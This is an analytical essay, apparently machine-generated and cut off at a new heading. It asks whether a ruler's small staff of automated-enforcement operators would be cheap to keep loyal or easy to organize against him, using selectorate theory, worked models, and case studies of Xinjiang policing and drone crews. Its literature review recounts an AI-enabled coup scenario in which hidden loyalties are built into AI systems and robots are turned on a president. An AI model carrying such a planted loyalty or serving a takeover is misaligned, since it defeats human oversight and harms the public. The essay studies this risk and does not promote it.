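# Small technical elites under a ruler: cheap to buy, easy to organize

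## Two claims about a small essential group

Rulers need police, soldiers, informers and clerks to enforce their orders. This limits what rulers can do, because enforcers want rewards and sometimes refuse to act. Machines and software already do part of this work, and several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect them to do most of it eventually. A ruler would then depend on very few people instead of very many. It is unclear whether that would make the ruler safer, because two plausible arguments about small groups lead to opposite conclusions.

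A ruler might need 100,000 police to keep the population obedient. *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 article from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the Stasi, the East German security service, had almost 100,000 regular employees by 1989, in a country of about 16 million. That is roughly one for every 160 inhabitants, not counting between 500,000 and two million informants. A ruler whose cameras, drones and software do the same job might need only 30 people to run them. The figure of 30 is illustrative, because no state has automated its security forces that far and there is no real group to count.

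Automated enforcement means surveillance, policing or armed force carried out mostly by machines and software rather than human agents. Its operators are the engineers, administrators and security staff needed to keep it running and under the ruler's control. The ruler is the person or small leadership that gives the orders and pays for loyalty.

### The arguments and where they collide

The cheapness claim holds that 30 operators cost little to keep loyal:

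1. An operator obeys as long as obeying pays better than disobeying.
2. The ruler can see to that with private goods, such as salary, housing or immunity from prosecution.
3. Private goods cost more the more people receive them.
4. Automation cuts the number of people who must receive them from many to few.
5. So the total cost of loyalty falls.

Some invented figures show how much room this leaves. Suppose that loyalty costs $10,000 a year per police officer on top of ordinary wages, so that 100,000 officers cost $1 billion. The ruler could then give each of 30 operators a hundred times as much, $1 million, and spend $30 million in all, which is 3 percent of the earlier bill. (How much each person can really demand depends on how easily the ruler can find a replacement, among other things.)

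The organizing claim starts from the same fall in numbers:

1. A single operator who disobeys usually achieves little, since the ruler can punish or replace one person. Enough of them must act together.
2. People act together more readily when each knows what the others want and can see who is holding back.
3. Thirty people who run the same system know and can watch one another, and 100,000 police officers cannot.
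4. Automation cuts the essential group from many to few.
5. So joint action against the ruler becomes easier.

A group of 30 people contains 435 pairs, few enough for everyone to know something about everyone else, while a group of 100,000 contains about five billion. The general idea that small groups organize better than large ones goes back to the economist Mancur Olson.

The two conclusions are compatible, because loyalty can become cheaper to buy while revolt becomes easier to organize. But they lead to opposite predictions about the ruler's security, since cheaper loyalty should make the ruler safer and easier organizing should make the ruler more vulnerable.

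Each claim also rests on an assumption that may not hold. The cheapness claim assumes that the price per person rises more slowly than the headcount falls. An operator who could bring down the whole system alone might ask for far more than a patrolman could, and in the example the saving disappears once each operator costs about $33 million. The organizing claim assumes that people who can watch one another will use this to find allies, but they may use it to report plotters instead.

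Suppose 30 operators replace 100,000 police while the ruler's revenue and the public's grievances stay the same. Cheapness dominates if the ruler becomes less likely to be removed or obstructed in a given year, and ease of organizing dominates if the ruler becomes more likely to be. The ruler was never perfectly safe before the change, since armies and police forces desert rulers too. Removal and obstruction may need separate answers, because operators might find it easy to sabotage an order but nearly impossible to take over the government.

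### Two kinds of reward and two obstacles to joint action

A private good is a reward that only its recipient enjoys, such as a parking space reserved for one employee. A public good, such as a neighbourhood street lamp, benefits everyone in the group, whether or not they helped provide it.

The lamp also illustrates the free-rider problem. Every household on the street would like the light, but each would prefer that the others pay for it, and if they all wait for the others, the street stays dark. A coordination problem can also keep everyone from acting, but for a different reason. Each person would act if confident that enough others will, and otherwise prefers not to. At a wedding, for example, many guests will happily dance once the floor is half full, but none of them wants to dance alone.

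The two cases differ in how people respond when they expect others to act. Guests who hear that their friends are about to dance get up too, but a household that hears its neighbours have already paid for the lamp keeps its money. Operators who dislike their ruler could be in either position. Some would join any plot that looked likely to succeed and are only afraid of acting too early. Others would leave the risk to their colleagues even if success were certain, so greater mutual trust would not persuade them to join.

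### What operators might do

"Acting against the ruler" covers at least three things, and the arguments above do not apply equally to all of them.

Operators can refuse by declining an order or resigning, which leaves the system running. One person can do this alone, but it hurts the ruler only if no other person or program can do the job.

The operators can stop the system, or some part of it that the ruler needs. This will often take several people, and the number who must act together is the stopping threshold. Stopping is a public good because it benefits the whole population, including operators who took no part, so there is a real risk that operators will free-ride.

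Members of a small technical elite can also take power themselves, by keeping the system running and making it obey them. The gains are mostly private goods, which the plotters can share among themselves and deny to colleagues who did not take part, so there is less temptation to free-ride. But the plotters may quarrel over the shares and over who will give the orders afterwards. A ruler has reason to fear both a stoppage and a takeover, but the ruler's subjects have much less reason to hope for a takeover, because it leaves the machinery of enforcement intact.

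### Why writers on AI expect the group to shrink

This expectation predates the current generation of AI systems. Roff (2016), in a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, starts from the theory of political survival developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In that theory, a leader stays in office by rewarding a winning coalition, the people whose support the leader needs, drawn from a larger pool called the selectorate. Roff worries about leaders using autonomous weapons at home. Linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity, such weapons could do the work of a large police force or militia without needing rents or pay raises. The leader might even use them to frighten members of the winning coalition, whose support earlier leaders had to buy.

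Roff considers the objection that governments consist of people, who want something in return for their support. Roff replies that this has been true of every tyranny so far because each used human beings, who are fickle, to terrorize the population. The reply seems right about the police and the militia, but Roff does not discuss whoever repairs the weapons, updates the software and holds the passwords.

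In *1984 finally has arrived*, Kling quotes Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright's point that no one has to pay a software program to read people's text messages. This point has the same gap, because someone still has to pay the people who keep the program running.

Besides the money a ruler stands to gain, automation weakens two restraints that human security forces place on a government, both described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). First, if a government antagonizes these forces too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, they can refuse particular orders, as whole organizations or as individuals. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security apparatus.

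Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", form no power bases of their own and do not challenge authority out of personal conviction. That condition is important because someone has to control the systems, and if that is a team of engineers, they may have convictions and a power base of their own. Kulveit and colleagues do not pursue this. They are concerned with people in general slowly losing influence, and they hardly mention the staff of the automated state.

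The fullest treatment is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organization in Oxford. They begin by observing that even dictators must rely on others, which spreads power through a society. Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. In their view, reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check throughout history, and civil servants can also blow the whistle or carry out an order half-heartedly. Replacing these people would remove those checks. Even partial replacement could matter, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

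Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument from economics. Elites have accepted public education, welfare and elections partly because they needed workers and soldiers and feared revolt. With capable AI and robots, production and military power no longer depend on the size or health of the population, and surveillance makes revolt less of a threat. Even a harsh feudal lord depended on a steward to run the estate, a marshal to keep discipline and a clerk to keep the accounts, but Carvalho argues that the new elite could do without such people.

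None of these authors treats full replacement as imminent. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) expects automated force to reduce governments' reliance on mass armies and make repression cheaper, but thinks drones are unlikely to replace the whole defence workforce in the near term. There will probably be a long period in which rulers no longer need a mass army but some staff remain essential.

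### What they say about the people who remain

*Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, says that drone and robot armies shift power from soldiers "to those who control these systems". That could mean the ruler who gives the orders or the technicians who make sure the drones receive them. The ambiguity makes the technicians easy to overlook, and the whole question depends on telling them apart from the ruler.

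Carvalho comes close to it by asking "who controls those who control the AI". But the controllers in that essay are owners of capital and political leaders, and the people at risk are the general public. Carvalho identifies rivalry between elite factions as one of the public's few protections, but leaves open whether a ruler's own technical staff might form such a faction.

Most of what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add suggests that staff have little power. Employees could hardly stop a chief executive or head of state who demanded unrestricted access to the most powerful systems. Once AI can do AI research, leaders can dismiss the researchers too, and after a coup even the ruler's closest allies can be replaced.

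Yet one of their illustrative scenarios points the other way. In the scenario, the US government puts all advanced AI development into a single project under a fictional director, Nathan Reeves. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the military's. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. This is the extreme case of the organizing claim, because a group of one has nobody to persuade and no one to free-ride on. It is also not obvious that a higher salary would have helped, since Reeves first acts out of fear of what the Pentagon will do with his technology. The scenario is not evidence of how likely any of this is, but it shows that the report's premises allow for it.

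Their remedies fit this reading. They want separate human teams to control different stages of AI development even after machines could do all of it, several officials to approve orders to large groups of weapons, and humans to hold the off-switches. Each measure increases the number of people who can say no. They wrote these proposals for democracies. A ruler who wants obedience above all has strong reason to leave them out, though one who fears someone like Reeves might want some of them.

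The literature is split on the direction of the effect, though the two sides do not argue with each other. von Knebel lists fewer coups among the ways advanced AI could cement autocratic rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator's totally loyal robots suppressing uprisings, which is consistent with the cheapness claim. The same passage then warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because insiders could plant instructions in them and people at the companies that build them could seize control. The disagreement is partly about who the plotters are, since the passage also counts foreign enemies and sitting leaders who want to escape legal limits, and neither group has much to do with operators. Even so, the passage comes closest to presenting the two claims together, though it does not weigh them against each other.

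A reader's comment under Roff's post gives the most concrete picture of the remaining staff. The commenter imagines riot-control robots that still need a good deal of remote supervision. The supervisors would be unarmed and fewer than the police they replace. Digital records would allow close inspection of their work, and they would work at a small number of sites, where a few armed loyalists could manage many of them. This is a serious answer to the organizing claim, because operators who know one another well may still not dare to act with a guard in the room and a log of every keystroke. But the guards are now essential too. They are a small, armed group who know one another, and the ruler has to pay them as well.

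## What a ruler must pay to keep a small group loyal

How much a guard or an operator can ask for depends on what they could gain by changing sides. Selectorate theory, the account of political survival that Roff starts from, is the best-known attempt to work this out. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. They wrote about governments, from monarchies to democracies, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who needs a particular group's support and could, if necessary, find other supporters.

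### Why supporters stay

In the theory, W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate from which the ruler draws it. In a one-party state, W might be a few dozen powerful officials and S everyone with a party card. For automated enforcement, the simplest reading is that W is the number of operators and S is the number of people able to do their jobs. This leaves out, for now, the generals, bankers and others a real ruler also needs.

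The number of supporters a ruler needs affects the kind of reward they get. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) give the example of a leader with $1,000 who could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader has to satisfy ten supporters, each can have $100 in private goods instead, which they prefer. With a hundred supporters, the private goods come to only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. A ruler who needs 30 operators will therefore reward them mostly with private goods.

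S affects how much the ruler has to pay. A challenger can offer the ruler's supporters the whole treasury once, but cannot credibly promise to keep them on afterwards. In the 2002 model, this is because each leader gets on better with some people than with others, for reasons such as friendship or shared ideology, and nobody learns the challenger's preferences until after the takeover. The new leader then forms a lasting coalition from the W people they get on with best. Someone who helped in the takeover has only a W/S chance of being included. With 10 places and 1,000 candidates, that is one in a hundred.

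The incumbent's supporters do not face this uncertainty, because everyone already knows whom the incumbent prefers. They stay because they would probably lose their place under anyone else, not out of honour or duty. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this reluctance to defect the loyalty norm.

### The price as a formula

The full 2002 model combines public and private goods. A simplified version with only private goods is enough for operators and has a one-line solution. It follows from the full model if we remove public goods, treat personal preferences as negligible and assume that doubling the money doubles its value to the recipient.

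The ruler has revenue R each year and pays each of W supporters an amount v. A supporter values next year's payment at a fraction d of this year's, so a patient person has a d close to 1. Staying loyal for good is then worth

v + dv + d²v + … = v/(1 − d).

The rival offers all of R to a new coalition once, which comes to R/W per person. From the following year the rival is the ruler, has the same problem as the old one and pays the same v, but a defector keeps a place only with chance W/S. Defecting is therefore worth

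R/W + d(W/S)v/(1 − d).

Supporters stay if loyalty is worth at least as much as defection. A ruler who pays no more than necessary makes the two equal, and rearranging gives the total bill:

Wv = R(1 − d)/(1 − dW/S).

With d = 0.9, a ruler who needs the support of one in every hundred eligible people spends about 10 percent of revenue to keep them loyal. The table shows how this share changes with W/S and the supporters' patience.

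| W/S | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A ruler can pay patient supporters less because they care mostly about future rewards, and the incumbent can promise more of those than the rival can. Supporters who expect the ruler to dismiss them next year are in effect impatient, and cost more. When W equals S, patience no longer helps the ruler, because every defector is sure of a place under the rival. The ruler then has to match the rival's offer in full.

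A ruler can use whatever he does not spend on loyalty for other purposes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that leaders can hold it in reserve to buy back wavering supporters in a crisis. If so, needing to spend less on loyalty makes a ruler safer as well as richer.

### Headcount and replaceability

The total bill depends on W and S only through their ratio, so the number of supporters has no effect of its own. This is a problem for the claim that small elites are cheap to buy, which depends on fewer people costing less.

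Suppose a ruler has revenue of $10 billion a year, an invented figure, and d = 0.9. The ruler first needs 100,000 police, whom 10 million people could replace, and then 30 operators, for whom the number of people able to do the work varies.

| People needed | People able to do the job | Total bill | Bill per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 police | 10 million | $1.0 billion | $10,000 |
| 30 operators | 3,000 | $1.0 billion | $34 million |
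| 30 operators | 300 | $1.1 billion | $37 million |
| 30 operators | 60 | $1.8 billion | $61 million |
| 30 operators | 33 | $5.5 billion | $183 million |
| 30 operators | 30 | $10 billion | $333 million |

Replacing the police with 30 operators drawn from a pool of 3,000 saves nothing, because the pay needed to keep each person loyal rises exactly as fast as the headcount falls. A rival who once had to divide the treasury among 100,000 people can now divide it among 30, so the ruler has to pay each operator far more. Loyalty also costs more when people are harder to replace. If only 33 people can run the system, the total bill is more than five times what it was for the police.

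The figure of $34 million per operator assumes a rival who can offer a whole year's revenue, so it is not a forecast. If the rival could raise only a hundredth of that, every bill in the table would be a hundredth as large, but the comparison between police and operators would stay the same. The table also leaves out ordinary wages, which do fall with headcount. A hundred thousand salaries cost far more than 30, even if the ruler pays the 30 very well. Automation therefore saves the ruler a great deal on wages, but it need not reduce the extra cost of preventing defection.

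The expensive rows also depend on how many defectors it takes to bring the ruler down. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides on a University of Chicago website, has a one-year version of the theory in which a leader falls after losing a single member of the coalition. The high figures make sense under that rule. In the 2002 model, however, the challenger must also assemble a coalition of W people. If running the system takes 30 people and only 33 know how, four loyal operators leave the challenger with at most 29, which is too few. The ruler then pays about 1.5 percent of revenue instead of 55 percent. Scarce specialists are therefore expensive to keep loyal if one of them can wreck the system alone, but much cheaper if a rival needs nearly all of them to take it over and keep it running.

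### Who gains from a larger pool

A ruler with 33 qualified people can cut the cost of loyalty from $5.5 billion to $1.1 billion by raising that number to 300. Raising it again to 3,000 saves less than a tenth of the remaining $1.1 billion. Because most of the savings come from the first replacements, a ruler needs only enough trained engineers that no operator can count on keeping a job under someone else.

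A ruler can enlarge S by training more people or by making the job easier. If good documentation and software let an ordinary administrator do what used to take a specialist, S grows without anyone becoming more skilled. This is a reason to expect operators' bargaining power to decline as the tools improve, even if their number stays at 30. Today's pay for rare technical skills is therefore a poor guide to what the same work will cost later.

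The operators' interests are the opposite of the ruler's. In the 2002 model, members of the coalition always lose when the selectorate grows, while leaders prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark that a leader's ideal is an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, since almost anyone could then join the inner circle but very few ever do. The equivalent for automated enforcement would be a large training programme with hardly any permanent posts. Operators who understood this would have good reason to avoid writing a manual and to train as few successors as possible.

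As long as the coalition is small, its members, like the ruler, prefer it to be smaller still, because each remaining member then gets a larger share. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this to explain why a king and his court both want to keep the court small. Operators might therefore welcome automation that replaces some of their colleagues, provided that each expects to stay.

### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

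American air traffic controllers seemed hard to replace in 1981. Their work took years to learn, air travel depended on it, and they had a strong union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization. On 3 August about 13,000 controllers, roughly three quarters of the country's total, walked out over pay, hours and retirement. The law forbade federal employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, and on 5 August he dismissed more than 11,000 who had stayed out.

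The striking controllers' employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had prepared for the strike. It put about 3,000 supervisors to work alongside some 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and about 900 military controllers. It restricted flights at the busiest airports so that this smaller workforce could cope. Within days, well over half of scheduled flights were running. The union lost its legal status that autumn, although the FAA needed years to rebuild its workforce.

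On paper, there were barely more qualified people than jobs. But the FAA found people whom a count of working controllers would have missed, and it reduced the number it needed by cutting traffic. In the theory's terms, S was larger than it looked and W was smaller. Operators who judge their importance by how many people normally do the work could overestimate it in the same way.

The strike is an imperfect parallel because no rival was offering the controllers anything. They withheld their work, and they lost because their employer could carry on without them. Selectorate theory, by contrast, concerns the fear of losing one's place under a new ruler. Being easy to replace weakens an operator in both situations, but the strike is evidence only about refusing or stopping work, not about taking power.

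The government also had time, because airlines could run a reduced schedule for months while the FAA trained new staff. A ruler whose cameras and drones fail during an uprising may have only a few days. In such a stoppage, the relevant S is the number of people who could take over in time, which may be close to zero even in a country with many engineers.

### Tests of the theory and the dispute over them

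No one has measured what it costs to keep the operators of automated enforcement loyal, so the evidence comes from other settings. *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which leaders played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed a large coalition relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed a small one more often paid particular people. Past supporters of small-coalition leaders also received more private goods in later rounds than non-supporters did, but past supporters of large-coalition leaders did not.

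This fits the idea that a ruler with a small coalition can reward the same people again and again. It doesn't show whether the cause is small numbers or replaceability, because in a group of fixed size a smaller coalition (W) is also a smaller share of the group (W/S). Bausch also found that small-coalition leaders kept more for themselves over time, which suggests that they narrowed their coalitions once they felt secure.

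*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tested the theory on a much larger scale, with statistics from many countries. It reported that larger coalitions went with better health, education and economic growth, even after controlling for the level of democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the book had not really controlled for democracy. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so the two effects are hard to separate. The book controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict, so everything the two had in common counted in favour of coalition size.

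Clarke and Stone repeated the analysis with democracy included properly. Of 70 estimated effects, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. For example, larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending. Clarke and Stone also found that the book's estimate of almost 13.5 additional years of life expectancy under the largest coalitions was more than four times too high.

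Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion. In new tests without the faulty method, coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more than the other aspects of democracy did.

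A footnote by Clarke and Stone matters more for the price of operators than this exchange does. It reports that W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data, so they are statistically the same variable. Even if the reply is right and coalition size matters, we cannot tell from those data whether leaders pay less because they need few people or because they can easily find others. The measures are also crude, since W can take only five values and S only three. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) have since built a new measure of W from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions, but the replacement pool still has to be measured.

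Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, doubt the reply because of these measurement problems. They also object that the theory treats all members of the selectorate as having the same preferences, so only a coalition's size matters, not who belongs to it. They point to South Korea, Taiwan, China and Vietnam, where narrow elites presided over rapid growth and provided public goods that the theory would not predict. They also criticize the original theory for leaving no room for revolts by people outside the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolutions to the model, but Gallagher and Hanson think the new version still gives rulers too few options.

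The objection about identical members is serious for operators, who do different jobs. Suppose a thousand people could fill 29 of the posts, but only one person understands the system that authenticates the ruler's commands. If a rival offers everyone the same bribe and d is 0.9, the ruler must pay that person almost ten times as much as a colleague to keep them loyal, because the rival would still need them after taking power. An average across all 30 posts would hide this difference, so a ruler should work out the pool separately for each job.

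Some operators may believe in the ruler and stay for an ordinary salary, and others may refuse certain orders at any price. The 2002 model includes personal attachment to a leader but assumes it is small, because otherwise leaders could keep some supporters without paying them. A ruler can exploit such attachment by hiring relatives and believers, if any of them can do the work.

A later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, questions whether W and S mean much in autocracies that have no working rules for choosing a leader. This may be less of a problem for operators than for politicians, because staff lists and access rights show fairly well who can run a system, though not who could learn to.

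### What African leaders pay their insiders

*How Is Power Shared In Africa?* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2012) comes closest to a record of actual prices. It identifies the ethnic group of more than 90 percent of cabinet ministers in 15 African countries, most of them autocracies, from independence to 2004. It treats a cabinet post as payment, since ministers have jobs and money to hand out.

Leaders shared cabinet posts among ethnic groups more widely than the usual picture of a single ethnic clique suggests. Groups with at least one minister often made up more than 80 percent of the population together, and posts were divided nearly in proportion to group size. The leader's own group got an extra 11 percent or so of the cabinet, which in a cabinet of 25 is the leader's own post and fewer than two others. The pattern also held for powerful ministries such as defence and finance. Liberia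 before 1980 was the major exception, where a minority making up 4 percent of the population held about half the posts.

Francois and colleagues explain this with two threats. A leader includes many groups so that those left outside are too weak for a revolution, and gives the insiders enough to keep them from attempting a coup. In their model, any insider may get a chance at a coup, for example by slipping cyanide into the leader's cup, and its success does not depend on the size of the insider's group. The leader must therefore give each insider what they would enjoy as leader multiplied by the probability that a coup would succeed. In the ten countries where they could estimate it well, leaving out Liberia, that probability averaged about 35 percent. About 32 percent of the coup attempts in their sample actually succeeded.

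This price depends on the number of insiders and how likely each is to succeed in seizing power, not on how replaceable they are. An insider who takes power personally does not need a rival's promise of a job, so the loyalty norm does not hold them back. In a simplified version, n insiders each have a chance p of seizing power alone, and the leader keeps any revenue not paid to them. The insiders' share of revenue is then np/(1 + np).

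If each of 100,000 police officers had a one-in-a-million chance of overthrowing the ruler, keeping them loyal would cost about 9 percent of revenue. Thirty operators with the same chance would cost almost nothing, but each operator probably has more power than a police officer. If each operator had a one-in-300 chance, the thirty would cost as much as the police, and at 35 percent each they would cost 91 percent of revenue. An engineer's chance could easily be above one in 300 if they alone hold the command keys, but it could be far lower if several colleagues must approve every change.

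## Who can stop an automated system, and how many must be bought

An engineer who can bring down a ruler alone costs much more to keep loyal than one who would need nine colleagues to do it. The cost of keeping the operators of automated enforcement loyal therefore depends on which jobs machines leave to people, and on how many of those people would have to act together. These jobs can be seen in some detail in a police data platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang and in the US Air Force's fleet of remotely piloted drones, both of which still depend on far more than 30 people.

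### The staff of a police data platform

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to gather data on residents and pick out those the authorities consider a threat. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* bases its description of the platform on a mobile app that officers use to communicate with the central system. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it.

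The builders work for companies. The platform's supplier is a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor, and another firm that CETC owned at the time developed the app. Human Rights Watch wrote to the heads of CETC and of the app's developer but received no reply before publishing, so outsiders can only guess how many engineers the system needs.

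Besides the builders and the police, there must be administrators who keep the central system running, issue accounts and enter the criteria for suspicion. Less is known about them. The system flags people who use more electricity than normal, carry a phone registered to someone else or leave their home area without police permission, and officers then investigate. Anyone with permission to edit these criteria can decide whom thousands of officers visit, without giving any of them an order.

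The people who act on the alerts are the largest group by far. Officers use the app to record personal details, such as a resident's exact height and the colour of their car, and to report on people the system has flagged. Supervisors use the same app to assign tasks and track how well officers perform them.

China Brief, a publication of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, counted 90,866 security jobs that Xinjiang advertised between August 2016 and July 2017. That was nearly twelve times the number in 2009, when riots broke out in the regional capital. About 95 percent of the jobs were for assistant police, who had little training and were to staff an estimated 7,500 small police stations. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* estimates that by 2017 the region had 478 police and other security posts for every 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 212 nationally.

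The authorities did all this hiring while installing some of the most intrusive surveillance in China. One likely reason is that better detection identifies more people to question, and questioning them takes police. The government of Xinjiang therefore enlarged its large group of enforcers instead of replacing it, and came to depend on a small group as well. Automation is supposed to eventually replace enforcers like the assistant police, while the builders and administrators would remain as its operators.

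*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares IJOP with five other systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States and face recognition in the Moscow metro. Governments or other customers had bought most of the six from private firms or developed them with such firms, so many of the builders were never on a government payroll. A ruler may not need the builders for long if the finished product is simple. According to investigations the paper cites, simple rules rather than machine learning determine whom the police detain in IJOP, and a rule about electricity use, for example, can be maintained without a data scientist.

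Analysts who check a system's output may also matter less than their numbers suggest. The Israeli military has said that analysts verify the targets recommended by Lavender, its system for identifying militants. Investigative reports describe analysts who spent only 20 seconds on each target, to check that it was a man. Analysts who approve almost everything have a formal veto, but a commander could abolish their posts and get much the same results, so their numbers would matter to the ruler only if they began to reject targets.

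### The staff of a drone patrol

Operating a drone takes many people on the ground. A widely quoted Air Force figure is about 168 people to keep one Predator, an armed surveillance drone, in the air for 24 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 for a patrol by a Predator or its larger successor, the Reaper. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, needed about 260, including some 160 image analysts. Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* lists the belief that drones need less manpower as a myth, and gives a figure of nearly 200 people for each round-the-clock patrol.

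The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) gives a similar total of 212, divided by job as follows.

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video crews | 30 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |

Only 28 of these people steer the aircraft or its cameras, and more than a third maintain equipment. They also work in different places. Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* explains that a crew near the runway launches the drone and hands it over by satellite to a second crew. The second crew usually works in the United States.

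Much of the headcount comes from flying around the clock. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, reports that the Air Force assigns ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each Predator or Reaper patrol, so that someone is always available while others take leave, train or do paperwork. Some published figures are much lower, partly because they count only the people on duty at one moment. Navy Matters (2018), a blog, quotes an Air Force general who said that operating a drone takes about ten people at any given time, against roughly 1.5 for a crewed aircraft. The figure of 170 or so includes everyone who takes a turn.

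Some of the staff are not in the armed forces. Norton found that the Air Force used contractors mostly to maintain drones abroad, and sometimes to fly them when it was short of crews.

Better design reduces the number of people needed. The Gray Eagle, the Army's relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically, and its operators steer by pointing and clicking. According to Norton, a company of about 128 soldiers, including maintainers, runs 10 to 12 of them, although it has no spare crews for rotation.

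The next generation of drones may need far fewer people. The Air Force is developing semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. A spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots* that units would need about a tenth of the usual staff. Air Force and industry leaders have said one fighter pilot can manage up to six of the drones. In an April 2026 exercise described in the same magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*, airmen ran one of the aircraft from a laptop, and its maker, Anduril, said a handful of maintainers with a few days' training had been enough.

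A tenth of 170 would be 17 people per patrol. The Air Force was flying 65 patrols worldwide when Norton wrote, so the total would fall from about 11,000 people to 1,100. But part of the expected reduction in staff comes from leaving the new aircraft on the ground. Beale Air Force Base's *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* explains that they will stand ready and fly very little. A ruler who wants to watch a city day and night cannot cut staff this way. Anduril's "handful" may also omit some people, since an Air Force photograph shows the company's own technicians working on the aircraft next to the airmen.

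### Engineers whom AI can replace

AI systems can now write and revise software, which makes the builders easier to replace than most other operators. A ruler with these tools could probably maintain a police data platform with very few programmers and, if any left, replace them within days or weeks.

Even if an AI writes the code, deciding whether to use it is a separate job. Engineers who check the AI's work still hold access rights, and a ruler who dismisses them must either give those rights to someone else or trust the AI and its supplier. A program that writes code also does not repair cameras or refuel drones.

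If AI keeps taking over the technical work, the remaining operators will increasingly be people whose power comes from their permissions to control the system rather than from rare skills. Many others could learn to do their work, and an operator loses this power if the ruler transfers the permissions to somebody else.

### How many must act together

The stopping threshold, k of the n operators, depends on how the work is organized and can differ between halting the system and taking it over. Spare staff raise the threshold for a stoppage because, if four of a patrol's ten pilots refuse to fly, the other six may be able to cover for them.

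Requiring several approvals raises the number of people needed to make an unauthorized change to a system and lowers the number needed to block a change the ruler wants. If all three administrators must sign every change, all three must conspire to make an unauthorized one, but any one of them can block the ruler. Sania and colleagues observe that centralized systems such as IJOP involve fewer institutions with the power to veto or constrain them. That suits a ruler who worries about obstruction, but it also leaves fewer people who can stop an insider from taking control.

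### The price of certain loyalty

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how the threshold affects the cost of loyalty. Suppose 30 interchangeable operators all want the ruler to drop some policy, and ten must stop work together to force the change. Each operator who joins a successful stoppage gains g, after allowing for effort and risk, while those who join a failed one get only punishment.

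Without bribes, members of the technical elite face a coordination problem with two stable outcomes. Either everyone keeps working or everyone stops, depending on what they expect of one another, and the ruler cannot be sure what they will expect.

To make loyalty the only stable outcome, the ruler must see to it that no more than nine operators would ever be willing to join. That means buying the other 21. Each of them must receive at least g for staying loyal, because that is what they would give up by refusing to join a stoppage that they expect to succeed. (The payment must also be one that would survive the ruler's fall, or they could not count on it.) The remaining nine need nothing, since nine people cannot reach a threshold of ten. In general, the ruler pays n − k + 1 operators, and the bill is

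(n − k + 1)g.

If any one operator can carry out a plot alone, the ruler must pay all 30, which costs 30g. If a plot needs all 30, one reliable operator is enough to defeat it, so the ruler pays only g.

Free-riding does not reduce these amounts, because the ruler has to guard against the case where nine operators have already joined and success depends on a tenth. In that case, even an operator who would rather leave the risk to others would join.

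For shared aims like this one, small groups are cheap to buy. If there were 30,000 enforcers and 10,000 of them had to stop, the ruler would pay 20,001g instead of 21g.

### When the conspirators want power

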